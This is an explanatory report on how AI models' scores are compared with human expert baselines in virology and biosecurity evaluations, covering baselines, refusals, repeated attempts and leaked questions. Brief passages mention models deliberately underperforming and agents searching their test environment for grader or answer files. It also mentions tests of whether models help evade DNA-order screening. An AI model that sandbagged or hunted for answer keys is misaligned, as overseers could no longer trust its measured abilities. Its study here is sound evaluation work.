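These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion when the model is far ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, about 40 points above each of the three expert figures. The discrepancies would have mattered in early 2024, when models were just catching up with the typical virologist. A model that scored 21.8% would have been above two of the expert figures and below the third.

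Restricting the test to text matters more for the models than for the virologists, whose score barely changes. A model may read text well and images badly, so its text-only score can't substitute for its score on the full test. Reflection AI makes the same point about Beam's text-only score of 52%.

### Linking scores through shared items

Matched scoring works only on items that both sides have answered. When two tests share some items, as two versions of the same test do, statisticians can use those items to put all test-takers on a common scale. They usually do this with item response theory. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that this method uses a table of who got which item right to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty at the same time.

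*AUDITA* (2026), a comparison of humans and AI models on questions about audio recordings, uses the common two-parameter version. The probability that test-taker j answers item i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the test-taker's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of getting it right. The discrimination aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability for guessing, which would be about 25% for a single-select item with four options and 3% for a multi-select item with five statements.

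Linking is easiest to follow if every item has a discrimination of 1. The logarithm of a test-taker's odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), is then θⱼ − bᵢ. Subtracting the model's value from the experts' value on the same item cancels the difficulty bᵢ and leaves only the difference in ability. In the invented example, the experts' advantage is ln(80/20) − ln(70/30) = 0.54 on easy items and ln(35/65) − ln(30/70) = 0.23 on hard items. The experts do better on both, regardless of how many easy items the evaluators gave them.

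Once evaluators have estimated abilities from the shared items, the formula can also predict how experts would do on items that only models have answered, and vice versa. If a model took a revised virology test, its answers would help evaluators estimate how difficult the new questions were, and the formula would predict how the original experts would have done on them. Evaluators would then not have to pay to recruit experts again for each version.

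Few researchers have used the method in this way. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, says that item response theory could measure models and humans on one scale even if they answer different items, but calls this potential "largely untapped". There are precedents outside risk testing. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), Lalor and colleagues used human answers to calibrate a language test for machines in 2016, and Gor and colleagues fitted a joint model to 155 humans and about 70 AI systems in 2024.

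One obstacle is the shortage of human answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. This is easy because a model will answer every question for a small fee, whereas a virologist costs far more and answers only part of a test. Many publishers also release only total scores, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links tests by their averages. It acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one test into two would double its weight in the results. Averages also can't show whether two groups found the same items difficult.

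### When linking fails for models

The prediction about new questions assumes that each question is equally difficult for humans and models of the same ability. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption differential item functioning. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines it as a case in which people from different groups have the same ability but unequal chances of answering a question correctly. For example, a question that depends on an obscure paper might be easy for a model that has read the paper and hard for an equally able virologist who hasn't. A question about how a culture looks under the microscope might instead be easier for the virologist.

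Research on educational tests gives reason to expect such differences. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) examined whether 18 language models found the same items difficult as human test-takers, and concluded that none was reliable enough to replace people in trying out a new test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites findings that ten models systematically underestimated how difficult a 1,031-item Brazilian national test was for humans, and that smaller models sometimes match human difficulty better than larger ones.

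The Brazilian result would matter little for linking if the models had found every item easier by the same amount, because that would only reflect higher ability. Linking goes wrong when the order of difficulty differs between models and people. If the new questions in a revised virology test are easy for models but hard for people, the formula will underestimate their difficulty for experts and predict too high an expert score.

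Statisticians can look for items that favour one group, but they have to assume that some other items are fair. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, shows why. Suppose a statistical model uses β for the difference in average ability between two groups, γᵢ for the extra advantage one group has on item i, and aᵢ for how strongly performance on that item depends on ability. Subtracting a constant c from β and adding aᵢc to every γᵢ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Statisticians therefore can't tell from the data whether a group is more able or has an unfair advantage on every item. If the whole written format suits language models, perhaps because they have read so many exams, no analysis of the answers alone will reveal it.

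A common check, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of answering a given question correctly within each band. This requires humans and models with similar total scores. Since GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist on SecureBio's test, its band would contain no experts. Researchers could compare the experts with weaker models instead, but the questions that are hard for a weaker model may not be the ones that are hard for GPT-5.5.

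A single measure of ability may also not be enough to compare models with experts. *General Scales* points out that results often depend on more than one dimension of skill. Reading a photograph of infected cells and recalling a protocol are plausibly separate skills, so a model could be far ahead of virologists in one and behind in the other. If researchers used text questions to link models with experts and then predicted results on image questions, they would be assuming that the gap between models and experts is the same for both kinds of question.

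*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) takes the stricter position that a model's score on a psychological or educational test can't be treated as equivalent to a human's without first establishing measurement invariance, which means that the items measure the same thing in both groups. Its main example is a personality test, where the answers matter only as signs of an underlying trait. But a correct answer to a virology question about a failed experiment is useful to the person who asked, whatever ability produced it. Even without invariance, then, matched scoring shows whether the model or the experts answered these particular questions correctly more often. The objection still applies when someone infers from those scores that the model knows more virology than a virologist, because that claim covers problems that neither has been asked to solve.

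## How expert answers become one number

After a model and a group of experts have answered the same questions in the same format, evaluators still have to reduce the experts' answers to a single score. They can do this in several ways, and their choice can determine whether the model or the experts score higher.

OpenAI summarized expert performance on its test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in two ways, as the median expert's score (57%) and as the score of the experts' consensus (80%). It built the test with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The 60 single-select questions, each with four options, cover things people learn only by working in the field or by trying a procedure themselves. In December 2024, OpenAI reported results in the system card for o1 (the safety report that accompanies the model). Every model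 scored higher than the median expert, and none scored higher than the consensus.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, keeps the consensus figure but replaces the median with the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. A month later OpenAI tested deep research, a model that searches the web and writes reports. It scored 68% or 72%, depending on whether it could browse, according to the *Deep research System Card*. The higher score was 15 points above the median expert's, nine above the 80th-percentile expert's and eight below the consensus.

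### Five baselines from the same answers

Suppose five experts answer ten single-select questions and score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. All five get the easiest question right. On the other nine, the number of correct answers is 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. On the question that two experts get right, the other three choose three different wrong options, so the right answer is the most common one.

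| Baseline | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | The middle expert |
| Mean | 52% | The average over all five experts |
| 80th percentile | 60% | The fourth of the five experts, counting from the bottom |
| Consensus | 70% | The group's most common answer to each question |
| Best expert | 80% | The top scorer |

A model that scored 65% would score above the first three baselines and below the other two. With so few people, even the 80th percentile depends on the formula used to calculate it. A spreadsheet that interpolates between the fourth and fifth experts' scores would give 64%.

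The mean and the median are close here, but an expert who gives up halfway can lower the mean without changing the median. Testing more experts tends to raise the best expert's score, making it harder to beat, even if the added experts are no better than the others. If experts average 22% and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of ten will typically score about 39% and the best of 36 about 45%.

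Luck also raises the 80th percentile. If every expert had a 57% chance of answering each of OpenAI's 60 questions correctly, their scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 60), or 6.4 points. The 80th percentile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 62%. OpenAI's figure is 63%. Its experts may therefore have barely differed in skill, and the 80th-percentile expert may have been a typical one who guessed well.

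For questions that need long written answers, OpenAI used another baseline, picked at random from the three highest-scoring expert answers in an earlier study. Forty-six biology experts then compared these with models' answers for accuracy, ease of understanding and ease of carrying out in a laboratory. A version of o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse requests beat the experts' answers on all three criteria. If OpenAI chose the top three separately for each question, the baseline combined different experts' best answers and had no weak subjects, which made it harder to beat than any one person.

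### Why a consensus outscores its members

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that consensus means treating the most common expert response to each question as correct. Taken literally, that would give the experts 100%, so the 80% presumably comes from marking those responses against the answer key.

A vote can be right more often than the people who take part in it, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

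10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The group scores 68%, although nobody in it knows more than 60%.

With four options the vote helps more, because people who are wrong may split between three wrong answers. If five experts each have a 57% chance of being right and their mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, the most common answer is right about 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. OpenAI's 80% consensus is therefore roughly what a vote among a handful of typical experts would produce.

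Real experts read the same papers and can share a misconception, so their mistakes are not independent. A majority vote lowers accuracy when most people are wrong. If five people are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right only 32% of the time. On OpenAI's test, a consensus score of 80% means the most common answer didn't match the key on about 12 of the 60 questions.

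Voting could matter even more on a multi-select test. If every item on SecureBio's test has five statements and errors are independent, a typical virologist judges about 74% of statements correctly. Five such virologists voting on each statement would get 89% of statements right and about 54% of whole items. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every individual virologist, so on these assumptions it would be about level with the committee of five. The estimate is generous to the committee, since virologists share some blind spots, but a model can clearly outscore every individual expert without outscoring a group of them.

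The consensus is harder to beat than a typical expert's score, so it is even less suitable for ruling out a capability but better for ruling one in.

### The baselines in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has changed both the baselines it reports and the names it gives them. It rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions as open-ended ones and had 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience answer them. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. In January 2025 two versions of o3-mini scored only 18% and 23%, although judges had preferred the model's long answers to those of top-scoring experts. By April, when OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* came out, only a version of o3 with web access and no training to refuse had passed the median, and no model had passed the consensus.

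OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mentions only the consensus of 54%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published six months later, attributes the same 54% to the 80th-percentile expert.

| Test | Cards from early 2025 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Consensus 54% | 80th percentile 54% |
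| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Consensus 80% | Consensus 80% |
| Virology | Average 40% (single-select) | Median 22.1% (multi-select) | Mean 22.1%, 80th percentile about 31% (multi-select) |
| TroubleshootingBench | – | 80th percentile 36.4% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

The 54% could be both the 80th percentile and the consensus score if the two happen to be equal, but one label may be a mistake. If it is the 80th percentile, about four of the 19 scientists did at least that well. If it is the consensus score, it may be higher than anyone scored alone. Consensus is also hard to define for open-ended answers, because people rarely word them identically and someone has to decide which ones count as the same.

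GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on this test, or 45.37% if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI reports that it fell below the threshold, which is true whichever name is used for the threshold. But Astra scored about the same as the median scientist, and its card does not give the median score.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's test. OpenAI called this figure the median in March and the mean in September. Its threshold for the test is now 31%, rounded up from the 30.8% scored by the 78th-percentile expert among 36 virologists.

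OpenAI uses the 80th percentile as its threshold on three of the tests and the consensus on the tacit-knowledge test. Using the 80th percentile there too would lower the threshold from 80% to 63%. Astra scored 63.33%, just above the lower threshold but far below the higher one. OpenAI still counts Astra as above the consensus, because the model refused many questions and its score rises to 90% if every refusal counts as a success.

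### Expert percentiles

Evaluators can report an expert percentile, the share of tested experts whom the model outscored, instead of comparing two scores. SecureBio put GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on all four of its knowledge tests, not counting one person who had answered only two questions on World Class Biology. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to reach the 100th percentile on the virology test, and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

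Because SecureBio compares the model with each expert on that expert's own questions, the model's percentile can differ from its rank by overall score. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the virology test, more than the 78th-percentile virologist's 30.8%, yet it beat only 75% of the virologists. With 36 people, the difference between 75% and 78% is one virologist, whose questions may have been unusually hard for Claude.

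A score at the 100th percentile means only that the model beat everyone who took the test. If a share x of all comparable virologists would beat the model, the chance that a random sample of 36 contains none of them is (1 − x)³⁶, which is 5% when x is 8%. A model that beats all 36 virologists could therefore still be worse than about one in 12 of their peers. With only 12 experts in the sample, that share rises to 22%. Neither calculation covers people unlike those in the sample, such as a sought-after specialist who had no time to take part.

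Chance also makes it harder for a model to outscore every expert, since any expert who answered only a few questions might get lucky. That makes GPT-5.5's results more impressive on the tests where no expert beat it. But those results don't show how far ahead it was, because an expert who scored 10% and one who scored 50% each count as one person outscored.

The percentile cannot rise once a model has beaten every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later model that again outscored every expert on all four tests. It scored 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, but the percentile would be the same for both models.

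### What "60% better than experts" means

AISI reports that models exceed its biology baseline by up to 60%. It measures this lead relative to the experts' score, as (M − E)/E, where M is the model's score and E is the experts'. The biology baseline is 38%, so a model with a 60% lead scored about 61%, or 23 percentage points more than the experts. The lead is not a percentile and doesn't show how many individual experts the model beat.

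AISI also reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts on laboratory troubleshooting. The experts scored 44%, so the models must have scored nearly 84%, a lead of about 40 percentage points.

Relative leads look largest on tests that experts find hard. A 30-point lead is a relative lead of 150% if the experts scored 20%, but 50% if they scored 60%. On one of AISI's troubleshooting tasks with images, the experts scored 64%, so a perfect score would be only 56% better. A model could therefore have a smaller relative lead on this task than on a harder one, despite scoring much higher on it.

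An error in the baseline also affects a relative lead twice, because calculating the lead means subtracting the baseline from the model's score and then dividing by the baseline. AISI elsewhere gives a baseline of 40–50% for biology PhD holders. A model that scored 61% would be about 52% better than experts who scored 40%, but only 22% better than experts who scored 50%. Reporting both raw scores avoids this problem and takes little more space than the percentage.

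### How precise a baseline is

A different group of equally qualified experts would produce a somewhat different baseline. If J experts each answer m questions, the variance of their average score is roughly

B²/J + W²/(J × m).

Here B is the standard deviation across experts of the scores they would get if they each answered very many questions. W is the standard deviation of a given expert's score on a single answer. For an expert who is right with probability p, W² is p(1 − p).

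If ten experts answer 20 questions each, their mean score might be near 20%, with a spread of 12 points between experts. W is then √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The variance of the mean is 12²/10 + 40²/200 = 14.4 + 8 = 22.4, so the standard error is √22.4, or 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, which puts the baseline at 20% plus or minus about 9 points. A model that scored 27% would be seven points above the average of these experts, but it might not be above the average of another ten.

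Doubling the number of experts reduces the margin of error from 9.3 to 6.6 points. Doubling the number of questions per expert reduces it only to 8.4, and with unlimited questions it would still be 7.4. Recruiting more experts usually costs more than asking the same ones more questions, but it is the only way to average out differences between experts.

An 80th percentile is less precise than a mean, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large if scores follow a bell curve. OpenAI tested 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that were never published online. The threshold is the experts' 80th percentile score, 36.4%, so it depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best experts. There is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that 12 randomly picked experts would all score below their profession's true 80th percentile.

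Evaluators often report very narrow margins for models because models are easy to rerun. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least ten times on the virology test and reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin covers variation between the model's runs, but not uncertainty in the experts' score. If a model this consistent were compared with the ten experts in the example, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.7² + 0.3²), or about 4.7 points.

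Repeated runs also don't remove the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warns that its 95% intervals can be too narrow because they capture the randomness of repeated attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems. For a score of 52% on 322 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions could be as large as √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points, about nine times SecureBio's margin.

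Testing both sides on the same questions reduces this kind of error, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. The variance of the difference is

Var(M − E) = Var(M) + Var(E) − 2 Cov(M, E),

where the covariance, Cov(M, E), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Suppose the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of 5 points. With separate sets of questions, the difference has a standard error of √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points. With shared questions and a correlation of 0.6, it falls to √(25 + 25 − 30), or 4.5 points.

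For specialist subsets, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by taking the difference Dⱼ between the model's score and each expert's score on the same questions, then dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √J, where J is the number of experts. This works as long as the experts answered similar numbers of questions and their sets did not overlap much. If the sets do overlap, one unusual question affects several of the differences and the estimate comes out too small. Pairing scores on the same questions also can't make up for having few experts, because ten unusually weak virologists would still make any model look good.

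### Wrong answer keys

All these calculations assume that the answer key is right. If the key is wrong on a tenth of single-select questions, someone who knows every answer scores 90%. Someone who knows 60% of the answers scores about 54%, if they rarely choose the wrong option marked correct in the key. The gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to 36, but the relative lead stays the same because both scores fall by a tenth.

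Errors in an answer key do more harm when they reflect a common misconception, because people who share it gain a point and people who know better lose one. This favours whichever side knows less. A model trained on the same mistaken source that the question writer used could also gain points.

Errors in the answer key do more damage in the multi-select format, because one mislabelled statement makes the keyed answer to the whole item wrong. If the key mislabels 2% of statements, about 10% of five-statement items and 18% of ten-statement items contain at least one error. A test-taker could then score much above 90% on the five-statement items, or 82% on the ten-statement items, only by matching the key's errors.

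The answer key for an open-ended question can be correct but incomplete. OpenAI has a set of 50 such questions drawn from scientists' experience. One asks for up to three suggestions for improving an experiment, but an answer earns credit only if it includes one particular step. A scientist who offered three other useful steps would score zero. OpenAI treats this set as background evidence, partly because the grading uses a single ideal response.

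A faulty answer key can't fully explain Astra's 41% on the open-ended ProtocolQA test, unless the graders treated the model more strictly than the scientists. At least some of the scientists who took the test, or all of them together, reached 54%, so the key and the grading allow a score at least that high. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI thinks models may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored only 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. Faulty or incomplete keys may partly explain why models would reach saturation at such low scores.

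Questions on which experts agree with each other but not with the answer key may have wrong keys. On the tacit-knowledge test, those would be among the 12 or so that the consensus got wrong. But the experts may be the ones who are wrong, because OpenAI designed the test around knowledge that few people have, and most experts should be wrong about some of it. Replacing the key with the majority's answer would remove the hardest legitimate questions along with the faulty ones, and it would automatically raise the consensus score. It is safer to show the disputed questions to new specialists who don't know which answer came from the key, ask them for evidence, and then rescore the experts and the model with the corrected key.

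## How the model's own score is produced

An expert usually answers each question once. A model's score depends on more decisions by the evaluators: which version to run, what software to give it, how long it may reason, how many times it may try and what to do when it refuses. Some of these decisions can change the score by tens of percentage points.

### Versions and safeguards

AI companies usually protect a model against misuse by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that block such requests. For its December 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested one variant with the biological classifiers switched off, a "railfree" variant with neither kind of protection, and others with the full safeguards ordinary users would face.

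No classifier blocked the virologists' answers, and the virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so they had little reason to hold anything back. Evaluators should therefore use the railfree variant when comparing the model's ability with theirs. The choice of variant made little difference on this test, since all four on SecureBio's chart scored between about 59% and 62%, against 21.6% for the experts. The variants' scores are corrected for refusals, so they don't measure how much help a user would get with the safeguards on.

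The variant without classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on the pathogen test but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and World Class Biology.

The model version can change during testing. SecureBio also tests whether models will help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also without classifiers, that refused all of them. A score for "GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers" is hard to interpret unless the evaluators say which variant they ran.

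### Tools and reasoning

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, which is software that gives it the questions and may let it search the web or run code. The human equivalent is a computer with a browser and the usual programs. On the virology test, the experts had web access, but Beam did not.

A harness doesn't always raise a model's score. SecureBio published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. On World Class Biology, the model scored about 68% either way. Publishing both scores lets readers separate improvements in the model from improvements in the software around it.

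Evaluators also decide how much a model may reason before it answers. Reflection AI used the highest reasoning effort each model offered and allowed up to 65,536 tokens of output at a time. A token is a word or part of one, so this is roughly 50,000 English words. The virologists had half an hour per question, which can't be converted into tokens but is too short for a person to write out that much reasoning. However, a model that used up its tokens before giving an answer got no credit.

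### Repeated attempts

If a test-taker has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 10% chance of success per try has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so evaluators could report its success rate as either 10% or 65%.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a real case of this size. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve about 73% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts.

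Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries. It reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher without much trouble. Stein-Perlman agrees, and adds that in real life people often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. That is true of programming, where someone can run ten programs and keep the one that works, but much less so of virology, where a novice with ten different explanations for a failed experiment would have to test them in the laboratory and may not be able to tell which to try first.

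The experts' scores come from single answers, so comparing them with a model's best of several attempts heavily favours the model. If a virologist had a 22% chance of answering each question correctly and three independent tries at each, they would get 1 − 0.78³ = 53% right at least once, about the same as GPT-5.5's average of 52.0%.

Real virologists would gain less than this from extra tries, because someone with a misconception tends to repeat it. The same is true of models. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine scores 10% whether it gets one try or ten. The formula works for each task separately, but applying it to an average over tasks of unequal difficulty overstates the gain.

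Evaluators can avoid the formula by reporting both the average result and the best one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of the model's hacking ability, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long scenarios and at least one success on nine of them. On the *ABC-Bench* task of evading DNA screening, Reflection AI's model Beam averaged 27.9%, or 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts on each target is counted. Beam ranks eleventh of 13 models on the first figure and fifth on the second.

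SecureBio runs each model at least ten times and averages the results, so the 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra estimates how often the model is right on a single try.

### When two evaluators test the same model

Stein-Perlman also compares results for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's tests, so the difference between the two evaluators was ten times the difference between the two models.

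Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though possibly for a good reason. A hypothetical human baseline of 0.4 would have been above the model's score in one evaluation and below it in the other.

Weak elicitation can hide nearly all of a model's ability. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta had been wrong to think its tests ruled the danger out. A model could also underperform deliberately, and its score would then understate its ability even with good elicitation.

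People need elicitation too, through clear instructions, practice with the format and a reason to try hard. But evaluators seldom get to test their experts twice, while they can rerun a model with a better prompt the next day. As evaluators get better at eliciting a model's performance, its lead over an old expert baseline can grow even if the model stays the same.

### Grading

Software can score multi-select questions by comparing each answer with the key and applying the same rule to everyone, but free-form answers need a judge. Three language models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, graded World Class Biology for Reflection AI, and all three were also among the 13 models it tested. Each therefore voted on its own answers. One vote can't pass an answer alone, but it can decide the result when the other two graders disagree, which could distort the ranking of the models.

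### Refusals

Suppose a model answers c of N questions correctly and refuses r. If refusals count as failures, its score is c/N. If evaluators leave them out, its refusal-corrected score is c/(N − r). OpenAI sometimes also reports (c + r)/N, which treats every refusal as a correct answer.

A model's score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of its pathogen test but, on the rest, scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Opus 4 therefore scored more than twice the 31% expert figure when refusals were left out. Counting them as failures would put it below 10%, less than a third of the expert figure.

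Neither number measures what Opus 4 knows about pathogens. A model that refuses over 90% of a 100-question test answers fewer than ten questions. The questions that Opus 4's safeguards let through are also not a random sample, and may have been the more basic ones. To find out whether Opus 4 was better than GPT-5.5, evaluators would have to compare the two on only the questions that Opus 4 answered.

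The share of questions a model refuses determines how much its refusal-corrected score can be trusted. The table shows three hypothetical models that each correctly answer 65% of the questions they don't refuse.

| Share refused | Refusals left out | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 35% | 65% | 42% | 77% |
| 90% | 65% | 6.5% | 96.5% |

If the model had answered everything, its score would lie between the values in the last two columns. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest, so it would have scored at least 42% and was clearly ahead of the experts. For a model that refuses 90%, the range is too wide to show anything.

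The same reasoning supports GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on the virology test. If refusals were counted as failures, the model would have had to refuse about 65% of the questions for its score to fall from 61% to the experts' 21.6%. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions when its classifiers were off.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Reflection AI counts only an explicit unwillingness to answer. On *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio also counts partial answers that cite safety concerns. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at the screening task, but it usually still submitted a partially correct answer. On another SecureBio task, planning a protein design project, it said it was refusing in every run but often provided much of what the task asked for. SecureBio drops such runs from the refusal-corrected score. On the planning task this removes every run, so the model has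 no corrected score there, although its raw score was above zero.

Refusals can also vary from day to day. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A refusal-corrected score from before the change would be based on a different set of questions than a score from a week later.

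Unfinished attempts raise the same problem. In 30 attempts at designing DNA fragments for *ABC-Bench*, Beam succeeded in 23, ran out of time in two and refused once. Reflection AI left out the two timeouts and reported 23/28, or 82%. Leaving out the refusal as well gives 85%, and counting all 30 attempts gives 77%. If evaluators leave out the model's timeouts, the comparison with experts is fair only if they leave out the experts' timeouts too.

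### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A model can sometimes find the right answer without knowing the subject. Question writers may, for example, make true statements longer or more cautious than false ones. Evaluators can check for such cues by hiding the question and showing only the options. In such tests on medical exams, some language models have chosen correctly more than half the time.

All-or-nothing scoring makes shortcuts less effective but doesn't eliminate them. If errors are independent, someone who can tell true statements from false ones 70% of the time by their wording alone will get 0.7⁵ = 17% of five-statement items right. At 74%, they would match the virologists' 22% without knowing any virology. A virologist could notice the same cues, but sees at most a few dozen questions, whereas a language model has learned from vast amounts of text, including many exams.

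In July 2026, SecureBio released VCT-v2, a version of its virology test that is harder to answer using shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If it had relied heavily on the cues SecureBio removed, its score should have fallen, unless the new questions were also easier. Experts scored 21.1% on the new version's text questions, which gives no sign that the questions were easier, though that figure doesn't cover the questions with images. The model's lead over the experts therefore probably doesn't depend much on the cues that were removed.

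Shortcuts matter more for models that score close to the baseline. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found a coding model roughly on par with human experts on the old version's text questions. If shortcuts added even five points to that model's score, it would score below the experts once those points were removed.

Leaked questions give a model a larger advantage. If a test and its answers get into the training data, the model may remember them, while SecureBio's virologists had never seen their questions. Agents may also look for the answers during the test. In the DNA design task, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful, and neither did the other models that searched. GLM-5.2 succeeded on every attempt without searching, so the task didn't require it. Experts working on their own computers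 have no test environment to search for such files.

New questions are the most reliable protection against leaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company, worried that its models had been trained on an older cyber test, built another from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws, which can't have been in its training data. But new questions need a new expert baseline, and the questions get older while evaluators recruit and test the experts.

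## What a score above or below experts says about risk

Even when evaluators have measured both the experts and the model well, they need a further argument to get from two scores to a conclusion about danger. When the model has the lower score, the argument usually has three premises:

1. The test is easier than the harmful task, so a model that could do the task would score at least as well as the experts.
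2. The evaluators drew out the model's best performance.
3. The model scored clearly below the experts.

If all three premises are true, the model lacks the capability. If the model beats the experts, the last premise is false and the argument fails, but it doesn't follow that the model is dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how falling short of the experts' score can be stronger evidence than reaching it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would reach the experts' score 95% of the time, and a model without it would do so 60% of the time because the test is fairly easy. If the model falls short, the chance that it has the capability drops to (0.3 × 0.05)/(0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 5%. If it reaches the experts' score, the chance rises only to (0.3 × 0.95)/(0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 40%.

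Poor elicitation makes a low score less reassuring. If clumsy software lets a capable model reach the experts' score only half the time, and an incapable model reaches it 30% of the time, a low score only reduces the chance that a model is capable from 30% to 23%. Saturation makes a high score less informative. Once capable and incapable models reach the experts' score equally often, a high score leaves that chance at 30%.

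A mismatch can weaken any of the premises. Withholding tools or counting refusals as failures hides part of what the model can do. All-or-nothing scoring can make the test harder than the task, because it gives no credit for a partly correct answer that could still help someone in a laboratory. If the experts had software that the model lacked, the model's shortfall looks larger than it is.

Evaluators who want to rule a capability out should therefore prefer differences in test conditions that favour the model. If a model scores below experts even with web access they lacked, it would probably score at least as far below them without it. The same web access would weaken a claim that the model beats experts, though sometimes only slightly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World Class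 Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

### The dispute over o1-preview

OpenAI relied on a rule-out argument when it released o1-preview in September 2024. It rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as medium, up from low for GPT-4o, because trained experts had found it significantly more useful than Google for planning an attack. A high rating was for models that could meaningfully help people with only basic training, and it would have required OpenAI to hold back the release until safeguards had reduced the risk. OpenAI said o1-preview could not give them that help, because making such a weapon takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

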